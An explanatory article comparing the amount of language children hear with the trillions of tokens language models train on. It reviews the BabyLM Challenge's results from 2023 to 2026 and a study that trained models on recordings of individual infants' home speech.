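# How much text language models need compared with people, and how they keep up with changing language

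## How many words people hear and models read

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting what comes next in existing text. Developers now train a single model on trillions of words, while a child starting school has learned to talk from hearing some tens of millions. Researchers describe this difference in terms of sample efficiency, which is how much a learner achieves per unit of data, here per word heard or read. If one learner forms English plurals correctly after a million words and another needs a billion, the first is a thousand times as sample-efficient at plurals.

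The difference also matters in practice because languages keep changing after a model's training ends. People pick up a new expression from hearing friends use it a few times, but a model has to learn it some other way, and the methods vary considerably in cost and success.

Before a language model processes text, separate software called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. "Cat" is usually one token, while "unfriendliness" may be three or four. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words.

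Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text such as "she put the kettle on the" and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software compares this guess with the real next token, say "stove", and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "stove" becomes slightly more likely next time. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, likens the process to sitting a baby in front of a browser that brings up random web pages all day. One full pass through the training data is an epoch, so a model that trains for ten epochs on a storybook goes through every sentence ten times.

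A model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so telling a chatbot your dog's name doesn't change them. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the training data. A model with a cutoff in June 2025 has nothing in its weights about a slang word coined that August, but it may still handle the word well if the user explains it in the prompt. Using information in the prompt without changing the weights is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the explanation stays in the prompt. A model's stored knowledge is therefore distinct from its ability to use a text it is given, and comparing models with people gives different results for each.

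### Counting a child's words

Researchers almost never have a recording of a whole childhood, so they take samples and scale them up. They record a family for some hours or have the child wear a small recorder for a day. Then they count the words adults speak and multiply the hourly rate by the hours the child is awake.

In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank estimates how many words children hear. He used two earlier studies that had transcribed the speech around 42 children by hand, and found a typical rate of 1,537 words an hour. If children are awake twelve hours a day, or about 365 hours a month, they hear 561,000 words a month. At that rate, a child has heard about 20 million words by the third birthday and 34 million by the fifth. The twelve hours are an assumption, and the estimate also assumes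 that adults talk about as much to a baby as to a three-year-old. Frank checked this second assumption against four other collections of recordings, from wearable recorders and head-mounted cameras, and found no significant change in the rate between 8 and 36 months. Beyond that age, the estimate is an extrapolation.

The number of words children hear varies a lot, even between ordinary families. In Frank's data, one standard deviation between children is a factor of 1.71, so a child in a fairly talkative home hears about 960,000 words a month, about three times as many as the 330,000 or so heard by a child in a fairly quiet one.

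In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) set rough upper and lower bounds on how many words people hear and read. The upper bound for speech is about a million words a month, or 60 million by age 5 and more than 200 million by age 20. Someone who also reads two or three books a week adds around 10 million words a year and could reach 400 million by age 20. The lower bound for speech is about a tenth as high, at 100,000 words a month, which makes about 6 million by age 5 and 30 million by age 20 for a person who does not read.

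Other estimates for a five-year-old fall within these bounds. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites one study with a range of 15 to 55 million words and another with 10 to 35 million. For older learners, *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) equates 100 million words with the input up to age 12. At Frank's monthly rate, the total by that age would be 81 million. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for an average person of college age, which is close to Frank's upper bound for a keen reader. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training models on small amounts of text, write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) that children can acquire a language from less than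 100 million words.

There is less evidence on differences between cultures. The tenfold spread rests partly on a study of North American babies, and the true range across the world may be wider. Children also overhear conversations between other people, so in communities where adults seldom address small children directly, counting only speech addressed to them would miss much of what they hear.

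### Counting a model's tokens

Training sets have grown about sixtyfold since 2020. Frank's 2023 article put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 500 billion tokens and Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 model, at about a trillion. Meta trained Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion. A year later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion (*Kimi K2*, 2025). The largest disclosed training sets are now about twice that size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained the smaller of its two new models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Microsoft used 30 trillion tokens to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 and another 3.55 trillion in a later stage, according to the newsletter article *Microsoft strikes out on its own*. Many companies keep their numbers secret, so larger training sets may be in use.

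Token counts are not strictly comparable between models. The Korean model in *Motif 3* (2026) trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer packs more text into each token than most do. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers its developers compared.

Some models also start with weights from an earlier model, and their reported token counts leave out the text used to train those weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Solar Open 2, another Korean model, reused part of its predecessor's weights and then trained on about 12 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens came from a stricter selection of a collection the model had already trained on, so the amount of distinct text is smaller than the total.

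### Working out the ratio

At three quarters of a word per token, Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. That is about 110,000 times the BabyLM organisers' 100 million words, and 375,000 times the 30 million words that a 20-year-old has heard at Frank's lower bound. The table shows the same ratios for an older and a newer model. It applies the English conversion rate to all text, although other languages and code split into tokens differently, so the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

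| Person | Words heard or read | GPT-3 (0.5 trillion tokens) | Llama 3.1 (15 trillion) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (33 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 5, lower bound | 6 million | 63,000 times | 1.9 million times | 4.1 million times |
| Age 20, lower bound, no reading | 30 million | 13,000 times | 375,000 times | 825,000 times |
| BabyLM organisers' figure | 100 million | 3,800 times | 110,000 times | 250,000 times |
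| Age 20, upper bound, keen reader | 400 million | 940 times | 28,000 times | 62,000 times |

Published ratios run from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold, or three to five orders of magnitude. As the table shows, most of that range comes from comparing different people and different models, with little disagreement about the facts. Warstadt and colleagues give a ratio of three or four orders. Against their 100 million words, that corresponds to a model trained on 100 billion to a trillion words, about as many as GPT-3 or Chinchilla. Frank estimates a gap of at least three orders between models and the most literate adults, and up to five between models and children. Dividing GPT-3's tokens by the keen reader's 400 million words gives 1,250. Dividing Chinchilla's tokens by the 6 million words of a five-year-old in a quiet home gives about 170,000.

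All of these ratios date from 2023, and newer models train on more text. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ratio ranges from nearly five orders of magnitude to more than six.

### Why a word is not always a word

Much of the data that models train on has little to do with learning English. More than half of the training data for MAI-Thinking-1 was computer code, and the rest included web pages, books, academic papers, news and text in many languages, according to the model documentation quoted in The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat*. A fair comparison with a child who speaks one language would leave most of this out. Removing the code, however, would only roughly halve the total of 30 trillion, leaving about as much as Llama 3.1's whole training set. The ratio for 100 million words would fall to ten only if over 99.9 percent of the text were irrelevant to the language in question.

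The human side of the division is also incomplete, because a word count leaves out what a child experiences along with the words. A child who hears "cup" often sees the cup, reaches for it and gets a reaction from the speaker. Frank lists this sensory experience among the possible explanations for the gap, along with social interaction and whatever evolution has built into the infant brain. Some models now train on images too. Moonshot AI trained the successor to Kimi K2 on about 15 trillion additional tokens of mixed images and text, according to *Kimi K2.5* (2026). There is no accepted way to convert hours of seeing into an equivalent number of words. People born blind learn to speak fluently, which suggests that the amount of visual data would be a poor measure of how much it helps people learn language.

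Even among spoken words, some probably help a child learn more than others. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that words from television may do less for a child than words from a parent who is pointing at something or looking at it with the child. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the speech that individual children heard, likewise concludes that the composition and coverage of the input matter as well as its quantity.

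Repetition also complicates the comparison. A model that trains for ten epochs on 100 million words has processed a billion words, even though researchers usually describe its training data as child-sized. Children hear some things many times, such as a bedtime story, but they don't hear all the conversation of their childhood ten times.

Frank also found that older children needed to hear a new word far fewer times to learn it. He fitted growth curves to parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say between the ages of 8 and 36 months. For comparison, he trained small models on between half a million and 24 million words of transcribed talk with children. The models improved by the same amount each time their training data grew by the same proportion. If these patterns hold more widely, no single ratio describes the gap between children and models, because a three-year-old learns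 more from the next thousand words than a one-year-old does. The analysis relies on statistical fit and parents' reports, so it does not establish the cause.

### Text for grammar and text for knowledge

Treating everything a model learns as "language" is probably the largest distortion in the ratio, because learning facts can take far more text than learning grammar. The rule that makes "the dogs bark" correct and "the dogs barks" wrong applies in a large share of English sentences, so a learner meets it constantly. But the year a minor treaty came into force may appear once in many billions of words, so learning many such facts takes a lot of text, however good the learning method is.

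The BabyLM results support this division. Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models, which had at most 100 million words to learn from, did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests cover grammar, practical language tasks and generalisation, and give no extra credit for encyclopaedic facts. A model may therefore need only about as much text as a person to learn grammar, and the figure of 110,000 greatly overstates the difference there.

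Knowledge also takes up space in the weights. DeepSeek's two models trained on almost the same amount of text, but the larger has 1.6 trillion weights and the smaller 284 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge but about as well on reasoning when it has more time to work. A five-year-old could not pass either kind of test, and an adult who could would know only a small fraction of what the model has stored. The gap between a model's trillions of words and a child's millions is partly due to this difference in what they learn.

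Frank is less impressed by what small models can do. He told *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026 that toddlers produce recognisable sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, becomes "a nonsense generator" when trained on 30 million (Wilkins, 2026, *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*). This is compatible with the BabyLM scores, since choosing the correct sentence out of two is much easier than writing a sensible paragraph. Writing a sensible paragraph also takes some knowledge of the world, and small models do better on subjects that require less of it. Frank points to the "surprising competence" of small models trained on simple children's stories, although a large language model had written those stories.

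He thinks in-context learning shows the human advantage most clearly. In 2023 he wrote that the ability appeared in models only at very large scales of training data, and that models trained on a human-sized amount of language lacked it entirely. A child whose language input is near the lower bound can still learn the rules of a new board game by listening to someone explain them. A large model can do something similar with rules in a prompt, but only after training on hundreds of billions of words.

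## The BabyLM Challenge and its limit of 100 million words

In the BabyLM Challenge, held every year since 2023, research teams compete to train models on small amounts of text. The Strict track allows 100 million words and the Strict-Small track 10 million. The larger limit is Warstadt and colleagues' estimate, rounded up, of how many words a child hears by age 12, and the smaller corresponds to the first two to five years of life.

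### Training text and rules

In the first year, teams in both tracks trained on text that the organisers supplied. Film subtitles made up 31 percent of it, and Wikipedia, including its simplified English edition, made up another 25 percent. Most of the rest was books, educational videos and transcribed conversation. Only 5 percent was transcribed speech to children, because fewer than 10 million words of it were available.

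For 2024 the organisers dropped the standard Wikipedia and used the whole English part of CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children. This raised CHILDES's share of the training text to 29 percent, although that includes the children's own speech. Teams could now also use their own text within the word limit, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024).

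At first, teams could train on their text as many times as they liked. The 2023 winner trained for more than 450 epochs on the 100-million-word collection, which comes to at least 45 billion words, and for more than 2,000 epochs on the smaller one. Since 2025, a model may process at most 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, counting repeats, which usually means ten epochs. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) says the rule changed because such heavy repetition is unlike childhood and favoured teams with more computing power.

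The challenge still does not limit computation itself, so a team can train a larger model or try many settings before choosing one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) defends this choice by arguing that, by some estimates, the entries use no more computation than a child's brain. It adds that counting arithmetic operations is harder for teams than counting words.

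### The tests

The main test is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. Each item is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". The model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of grammar, and guessing gives a score of 50 percent. For comparison, twenty paid participants each judged 335 pairs. Individually, they chose the correct sentence about 89 percent of the time, and their pooled answers were correct 96 percent of the time.

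The other tests cover different abilities. The examples for GLUE, EWoK and entity tracking are illustrations of the type of question.

| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP supplement | Grammar of questions and dialogue | If one speaker asks "Can I ...?", the reply should begin with "You", not "I" |
| GLUE and SuperGLUE | Understanding of short texts | Does "An animal is asleep" follow from "A dog is sleeping on the porch"? |
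| MSGS | Whether a model generalises from grammar or from surface features | After training with "The big dog barked" labelled 1 and "A dog barked" labelled 0, which label does "A big dog barked" get? |
| EWoK | Basic knowledge of the world | If the cup is inside the box, is the box bigger or smaller than the cup? |
| Entity tracking | Following changes in a described scene | The key is in box 1. Tom moves it to box 2. What is in box 1? |
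| Wug tests | Forms of invented words | Is the past tense of "veed" "veeded", "ved" or "vode"? |

In the MSGS example, the label 1 could mean "contains an adjective" or "contains the word *the*". The new sentence has an adjective but no *the*, so the model's answer shows which rule it learned.

GLUE and MSGS require fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on labelled examples of the task. The organisers first tried giving small models the questions directly, with or without worked examples in the prompt, but the results were often no better than chance. They also removed items containing words that were missing from the training text or very rare in it, so the tests are a poor measure of vocabulary. In 2025 they added measures of human-likeness, such as whether the words a model predicts poorly are also the ones people read slowly.

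### 2023: ELC-BERT against Llama 2

ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both tracks in 2023. It is a masked language model, which means it is trained to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. If "kettle" is hidden in "she put the kettle on the stove", the model can use "stove" as a clue. A model that predicts the next word, like Llama or GPT, could use only "she put the".

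Language models process text in a stack of layers, and each layer normally works on the output of the one before it. In ELC-BERT, each layer receives a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, and the model learns the weights in training. The mixing was probably not why ELC-BERT won, because Mueller and colleagues cite later work in which the underlying design, LTG-BERT, did about as well without it. LTG-BERT combines several earlier improvements to masked models, and the runner-up in the Strict track used it too.

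For comparison, the organisers ran the same tests on two models trained on far more text: Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, and RoBERTa-base, a smaller masked model from 2019.

| Test | ELC-BERT, 100 million words | RoBERTa-base | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 85 | 87 | 84 |
| BLiMP supplement | 77 | 76 | 75 |
| GLUE | 78 | 79 | 84 |
| MSGS (from −100 to 100) | 47 | 24 | 26 |
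| Weighted total | 74 | 70 | 71 |

ELC-BERT thus roughly matched Llama 2 on grammar and clearly lost to it on GLUE, even though ELC-BERT was fine-tuned for those tasks and Llama 2 had only examples in its prompt. Without MSGS, which counts for 20 percent of the total, Llama 2 would have come out slightly ahead. The MSGS result is also somewhat doubtful, since *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* gives ELC-BERT scores of only about 10 and −1 on the same scale. The claim that a model trained on 100 million words outperformed one trained on trillions is therefore true of the total, but its only large advantage was on one unusual test.

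### 2024: combining two ways of training

Charpentier and Samuel won both tracks again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which is trained to predict both masked words and next words. A masked model normally predicts a hidden word at that word's own position. GPT-BERT predicts it one position earlier, as a next-word model does, so one network can learn both tasks. Charpentier and Samuel found that one part next-word prediction to seven parts masked prediction generally worked well.

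Trained on 100 million words, GPT-BERT scored 86.1 on BLiMP, 2.5 points below the individual human score, and 81.5 on GLUE. It averaged 75.7 over all the text tests, compared with 67.8 for the runner-up. Trained on 10 million words, it scored 81.2 on BLiMP, the best result in the Strict-Small track. That is lower than the 84 Llama 2 scored the year before, although Mueller and colleagues write that one Strict-Small model beat Llama 2 on BLiMP.

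GPT-BERT's training text was not very childlike. Only a third came from the BabyLM collection. Another third was educational web pages, and the rest came from Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a large language model. The text used to train that larger model did not count towards the limit, although GPT-BERT may have benefited from it.

Every entry was weak on world knowledge. The best score on EWoK was 58.4, compared with 50 for guessing. Many teams had first reported scores of 60 to 70, but the way the scoring software handled ties had probably inflated them. Scores on the text tests rose with the amount of computation a team used, which was one reason for the later limit on epochs.

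### 2025: ten epochs

Under the new limit, no entry in the Strict track beat the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained for ten epochs as a baseline. The best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tests, while the winning entry, Simple Diffusion, averaged 58.4. Simple Diffusion is also a masked model, but the share of words hidden varies widely during training. According to the online abstract of Charpentier and colleagues' paper, Strict entries outperformed earlier methods, but the scores in the paper don't support this.

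In Strict-Small, a masked model by Lukas Edman and Alexander Fraser beat the best baseline by 58.3 to 57.3. Masked training usually hides words at random, so much of the training goes to easy ones such as "the". Edman and Fraser more often hide the tokens that the model predicts poorly. The method helped with the forms of invented words, but the model scored only 8.4 on human-likeness, against 19.8 for a plain GPT-2. MoEP, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, had the best human-likeness score in Strict-Small, at 31.5.

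Models trained with more computation no longer scored clearly higher in either track. BLiMP scores were also lower than in 2024, at 77 for Simple Diffusion and 71 for Edman and Fraser's model. The earlier high scores apparently came partly from better methods and partly from repeated training and the choice of text.

### Easy-to-hard ordering, images and teachers

Children hear simple language before complicated language, so many teams have tried ordering the training text the same way. This was the most popular approach in 2023, when 13 of the 31 teams used some version of it. They sorted text by sentence length, word frequency or grammatical complexity, among other things, and most saw no consistent improvement. In 2024, entries with an ordered curriculum scored 3.6 points lower on average after allowing for the other methods they used, although the difference fell just short of statistical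 significance.

Some newer curricula work better. Two projects from 2025 chose what the model saw next by its own uncertainty or by each example's effect on its predictions. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the gains to grouping similar examples together, regardless of the direction of the order. In 2026, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* described a curriculum that added 8.5 points on the BLiMP supplement but slightly lowered the score on BLiMP itself. The paper does not make a general case for easy-to-hard ordering.

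Adding images has also produced poor results. Three teams entered the image track in 2024, and none beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 averaged 49.0 on the language tests, compared with 55.8 for the better baseline. The organisers supplied the images already processed. A paper at the 2025 workshop argued that this held models back, and its own models outperformed the baselines. The poor results are therefore better evidence about current ways of combining text and images than about whether seeing things helps children learn words.

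In the 2025 round, teams could also use a larger model as a teacher. In the winning entry, the small model continued a story and Llama graded the continuation for readability, coherence and creativity. Training then made highly graded continuations more likely. The small model averaged 54.4 on the language tests, compared with 54.1 for the organisers' teacher-based model and 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which had no teacher. Gul and colleagues dropped the separate image and teacher tracks for 2026, but teams may still use images or a teacher in the main tracks.

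### 2026: three languages, and a Chinese contest

The 2026 round added a multilingual track, in which models train on up to 100 million words in total of English, Dutch and Chinese. Dutch is closely related to English and uses the same script, while Chinese is distant from both. The text comes from BabyBabelLM, a collection of child-appropriate material in 45 languages. Each language has 100 million, 10 million or 1 million words, depending on how much material exists. Gul and colleagues adjust these counts because the same content takes different amounts of text in different languages. They also removed toxic passages from the English collection after researchers found more hateful and sexualised language in it than in the training text of larger models such as BERT.

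An official report with final results does not seem to be out yet, so the available scores come from individual entries. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their entry ranked first in the multilingual track at the time of submission, with an average of 52.4 against 45.9 for the organisers' baseline. They joined short snippets of text into passages of 512 words, since many lines of transcript are a single word such as "Right". They then used a model from the Chinese company Alibaba to shorten each passage to about 200 words and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. They trained their own model on the three versions one after another, so it could use the first to help predict the others.

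On the tests that were public from the start, joining the snippets raised the average from 39.5 to 45.8, and all later steps together added another 4.4 points. Most of the gain over the baseline came on tasks with fine-tuning. On the tests without fine-tuning, the English score rose from 56.4 to 61.4, and the Dutch and Chinese scores rose by less than two points each. The method is useful for building small models, but it is a weak test of learning from 100 million words, because the model that rewrote the text had trained on far more.

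The best English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard was 80.75 on 6 May 2026, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026). The same paper introduces a model trained on 100 million words of French, which scored 85.97 on a Quebec French counterpart of BLiMP. The two tests contain different items, so the higher score does not mean that French is easier to learn. On EWoK, the wide model in *Relational Attention* scored 59.54, the highest in the Strict track when the paper was written but only about one point above GPT-BERT's 2024 result.

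A separate contest for Chinese also took place in 2026. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports that 18 teams reached the final stage. The contest had three tracks: language understanding, similarity to human language processing, and knowledge of Chinese characters. BabyDragon-v4 came first overall and in the character track. The winner in language understanding scored 60.99, barely ahead of a team that scored 60.75 and finished seventh overall. As in the English contest, masked models and next-word models both took part, and a masked model won the language-understanding track.

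### What BabyLM shows about children

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear fits many possible grammars, so they must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one. Some psychologists and philosophers have used language models to dispute this "poverty of the stimulus" argument. A model that had no such constraints and learned grammar from as many words as a child hears would be a counterexample.

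*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, from September 2026, concludes that BabyLM has not produced a model that learns language as a child does. It objects to the training text and to repeated passes over it. Researchers don't agree on what a childlike collection of text should contain, and the winners' collections vary greatly. Transcribed speech made up only about 19 percent of GPT-BERT's training text, and the 2025 Strict-Small winner was trained on no speech addressed to children. Masked models also see the words after a gap and, unlike children, don't learn to produce sentences.

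The second objection concerns grammar that is rare in speech to children. In English, the question form of "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" is "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" A speaker has to move the main clause's "does" to the front. A learner who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would get "Doesn't Mary who like her car does like her bike?" Researchers trained two small networks on 9.6 million words from CHILDES and tested which rule they followed. One favoured the correct rule in 26 percent of cases and the other in 15 percent.

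The third objection is that childlike text makes no consistent difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61 on BLiMP whether the text came from CHILDES or from Wikipedia. According to the retrospective, the kind of language these models receive should matter if they learn the way children do.

The organisers can answer some of these criticisms. Warstadt and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that BLiMP might overstate how close models are to people, but replied that linguists use the same kind of sentence pairs to study grammar in humans, and that near-human scores reflect real grammatical generalisations. The amount of speech that adults address to children also varies at least tenfold across cultures and social groups, so no single share of child-directed speech would be right. BabyLM also has aims that don't depend on a model resembling a child, such as making training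 more efficient and giving researchers without large budgets a way to take part. BabyLM Challenge (2026), the contest's website, describes small-scale training as a sandbox for methods that might later work on large models.

The evidence on rare grammar also has a gap, because it comes from weaker models than the contest's winners. The retrospective contrasts GPT-BERT's score of 81 on BLiMP with a GPT-2 model's 65 on PoSH-Bench, a set of sentence pairs built around the poverty of the stimulus. Both models had trained on 10 million words, but GPT-2 scores only 66 on BLiMP at that size, so most of the apparent drop comes from comparing two different models. GPT-2's failures on question formation are more convincing, because it stayed close to chance with both 10 million and 50 million words.

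The retrospective is right that BabyLM does not refute Chomsky. It acknowledges in its footnotes that the organisers never said it did, and adds that the models' failures don't prove him right either. The argument about childlike text is weaker, because BLiMP mostly covers constructions that occur in any large sample of English, and models might learn these equally well from Wikipedia or from conversations with toddlers.

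### How much grammar 100 million words buy

Much of what models learn about common English grammar comes from the first 10 million words. A series of masked models trained mainly on Wikipedia scored 59 on BLiMP with 1 million words, 73 with 10 million and 80 with 100 million. The contest winners ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT scored only about five points higher with 100 million words than with 10 million. The best result with 100 million words is 86 with unlimited epochs and about 81 on the May 2026 leaderboard, where the ten-epoch limit applied. A typical person scores 89. A child's amount of text is therefore nearly enough for models to learn agreement, pronouns and other everyday grammar, although the best results took much more repetition than a child gets.

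Models learn much less in other areas from the same amount of text. After three years of attempts, they still do little better than guessing on knowledge of the world. They also do badly at judging what people mean beyond the literal words. Researchers at the 2025 workshop tested whether small models detect when a speaker gives too little information, says something false or changes the subject. The models improved between 10 million and 100 million words but stayed well behind children, especially at recognising how much information an answer should contain. Small models also learn "the" before "a", probably because "the" is more frequent, whereas children start using "a" first.

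The contest also supports Frank's observation that models trained on a human-sized amount of language lack in-context learning. In 2025, Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing fine-tuning with prompts, but kept fine-tuning because the models lacked this ability. They cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind in-context learning developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, nearly twice what a Strict model may process in all ten epochs.

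## Models trained on recordings of one child's life

BabyLM models train on a mixture of text that no single child heard. A few research groups have instead recorded individual children for months or years and trained a separate model on each child's recordings. They can then compare what each model learns with what that child learned from the same speech.

The largest of these experiments is part of the First 1,000 Days project at Princeton University. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a March preprint, describes the results, and the journal *Science* published the study in the autumn.

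### A thousand days of speech

*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. This produced about 1.18 million hours of raw audio and video. Software then searched the recordings for speech near the child and transcribed it.

So far, the researchers have trained models for eight of the children. Each child's recordings contain 1,900 to 6,600 hours of audio and roughly 6 to 27 million words. Raviv and colleagues estimate a typical rate of 3,500 words an hour in these homes, more than twice Frank's figure of 1,537, although they averaged only over stretches of continuous talk and counted all speech near the child.

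The models trained on synthetic speech rather than the original recordings, which were full of noise and echo. For each household, a speech synthesiser read the transcripts aloud in eight clear female voices. One voice imitated the child's mother and read 30 percent of the material. This kept the words and their order but removed background noise, overlapping talk, the speakers' own intonation, and the voices of men and children. An infant has to learn to pick words out of household noise, but here other software, trained on far more speech than any child hears, had already done so.

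Each model received the speech its child had heard, in the same order, one day at a time. Training started at a simulated age of two months with two hours of speech a day. The daily amount rose to eight hours by 14 months, because older babies are awake longer, and then stayed the same.

### Encoder, decoder and dictionary

The model starts with random weights and no information about English sounds or where words begin and end. It learns in two stages, and a third component keeps track of the words.

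1. The encoder turns sound into labels. It divides the audio into slices of 20 milliseconds and gives each slice one of 512 labels. Nobody decides in advance what the labels stand for. During training, 80 percent of the input is hidden, and the encoder predicts the labels of the missing parts from the rest. Similar speech sounds gradually come to share a label, so the vowel in "cup" might become five slices in a row with label 87.

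2. The decoder predicts which label comes next. Slices in a row with the same label first merge into one unit, and the decoder then works much like a model that predicts the next word, except that its units are fragments of sound. Once "kettle" has occurred often enough, the beginning of the word makes the rest of its sounds predictable.

3. The dictionary lists the words that the decoder predicts reliably. At the end of each simulated week, the researchers test the model on the following week's speech, which it has not yet trained on. A word scores a success if the predictions hold up for at least 90 percent of its duration, and it enters the count of learned words after 15 successes. The transcript supplies the spelling and shows where each word starts, so the dictionary is mainly a record of progress.

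The model also goes back over earlier speech at the end of each day, a step Raviv and colleagues call replay. After one pass through the day's speech, the software draws a sample of the same length from past speech, mostly from recent days, and repeats it many times. With 25 exposures in total, a day with eight hours of speech becomes 200 hours of training material. Simulating 30 months of childhood took 42 hours on a single graphics processor.

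### What the models learned

The researchers first trained a model on the recordings of a girl they call Coral. They tested it on phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the "p" and "b" in "pat" and "bat". It had learned 38 of the 39 English phonemes in the test by about 15 months. The one it missed was the sound in the middle of "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. The models for all eight children learned between 36 and 38 phonemes, most of them within 12 to 15 months. The results in the *Science* version seem similar, since a Russian news report on it, *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова* (Antipov, 2026), gives about 37 phonemes in 15 months.

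A phoneme counted as learned once 30 percent of its occurrences received labels used mostly for that phoneme, which is a fairly lenient criterion.

To compare vocabulary, Raviv and colleagues used a standard checklist on which parents mark each month what their child understands. It contained 649 single words after they removed phrases and a few personal items. Coral understood 97 of them at 12 months. Her model learned nearly the whole list by 24 months, at a pace similar to hers, and its total vocabulary reached the thousands. Across the eight children, a model and its child reached the same share of the list, such as 10 or 50 percent, an average of 22 days apart.

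The model learned far fewer words when the amount of speech was greatly reduced. With 10 percent of Coral's daily speech, a little under an hour, it learned none of the 649 words by 24 months. With 30 percent it learned 80, and with 70 percent it learned about nine tenths as many as from the full recordings. The reduction had a larger effect on rarer words. Half of the daily speech was enough for only 19 percent of the total vocabulary, counting forms like "eat" and "ate" as one word.

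Without replay, the model failed to learn even from the full recordings, and Antipov writes that it had not learned a single word by Coral's second birthday. The preprint reports that the model had difficulty learning words with one to five exposures. About 25 to 30 exposures were enough, and more added little.

### How close the match with the children is

A word counts as "learned" in this experiment if the model can predict its sequence of sounds. The model can complete the sound of "cup" but has no information about cups, because it was trained only on speech. Coral's parents, by contrast, reported whether she understood a word. So although the two curves rise at a similar rate, they measure different abilities.

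The test for words is also lenient in some ways. A prediction can pass with a fairly low probability, as long as it stays above 5 percent and does not drop sharply in the middle of a word. A word also still counts as learned if the model later forgets it. Raviv and colleagues tried other thresholds and found similar growth curves, so the exact cut-offs probably don't explain the result.

A larger problem is that the researchers adjusted three settings to fit each child. They chose the number of exposures from 25, 30, 35 and 40 to give the best match. They based how often the weights change on the age at which the child understood 50 words. They set the point at which the decoder starts learning at full speed using the age at which the child knew about half the list. They then present the close agreement on this halfway age as evidence that the models capture individual differences, but much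 of that agreement follows from how they set up the models.

According to Antipov, models with identical settings learned at almost the same pace, while the children's halfway ages ranged from 12 to 22 months. What each child heard therefore explained little of why some learned faster than others. Learning speed depended mostly on the settings, and nobody has measured their equivalents in a child's brain.

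Other comparisons depend less on the fitting. The models' learning curves only partly matched the children's in steepness, since the models started slightly later and then learned faster. Nouns appeared in much the same order in the children and in the models with long training periods. This is better evidence, although almost any learner would probably pick up common words early.

Some of the curves are also extrapolations. Parents reported what their children understood only up to 16 months, and the researchers extended the curves by assuming that each child would eventually know all 649 words. For the slower children, even the halfway age is an estimate. Three of the eight models ran out of recordings after 14 to 20 months, so their later vocabulary is extrapolated as well.

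Coral's recordings contain about 10 million words a year, or 830,000 a month. A child at Frank's lower bound hears 100,000 a month, 12 percent as many. In the experiment with less speech, Coral's model learned no words from the checklist when trained on 10 percent of her speech. A child in a fairly quiet home hears 330,000 words a month, 40 percent as many, and still learns to talk. The results support Raviv and colleagues' conclusion that models of this kind need very dense recordings. They also suggest, though the preprint does not discuss this, that the model is less sample-efficient than many children, even with replay.

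### Replay as a model of memory

Raviv and colleagues compare replay to what happens in the brain during sleep. They cite evidence that groups of cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, repeat activity patterns from earlier experience during sleep. They also cite a study in which sleep helped infants generalise the meanings of new words. On this view, a child learns more from each sentence because the brain processes it again later.

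Coral's model needs about 10 million words for each year of her life, a realistic amount for a child in a talkative home. But it is exposed to them 25 to 30 times, so it processes 250 to 300 million words a year. Replay therefore improves sample efficiency, which is based only on the words heard, but requires more computation. The same is true of the BabyLM winners that trained for hundreds of epochs, although Coral's model could only return to days it had already been through.

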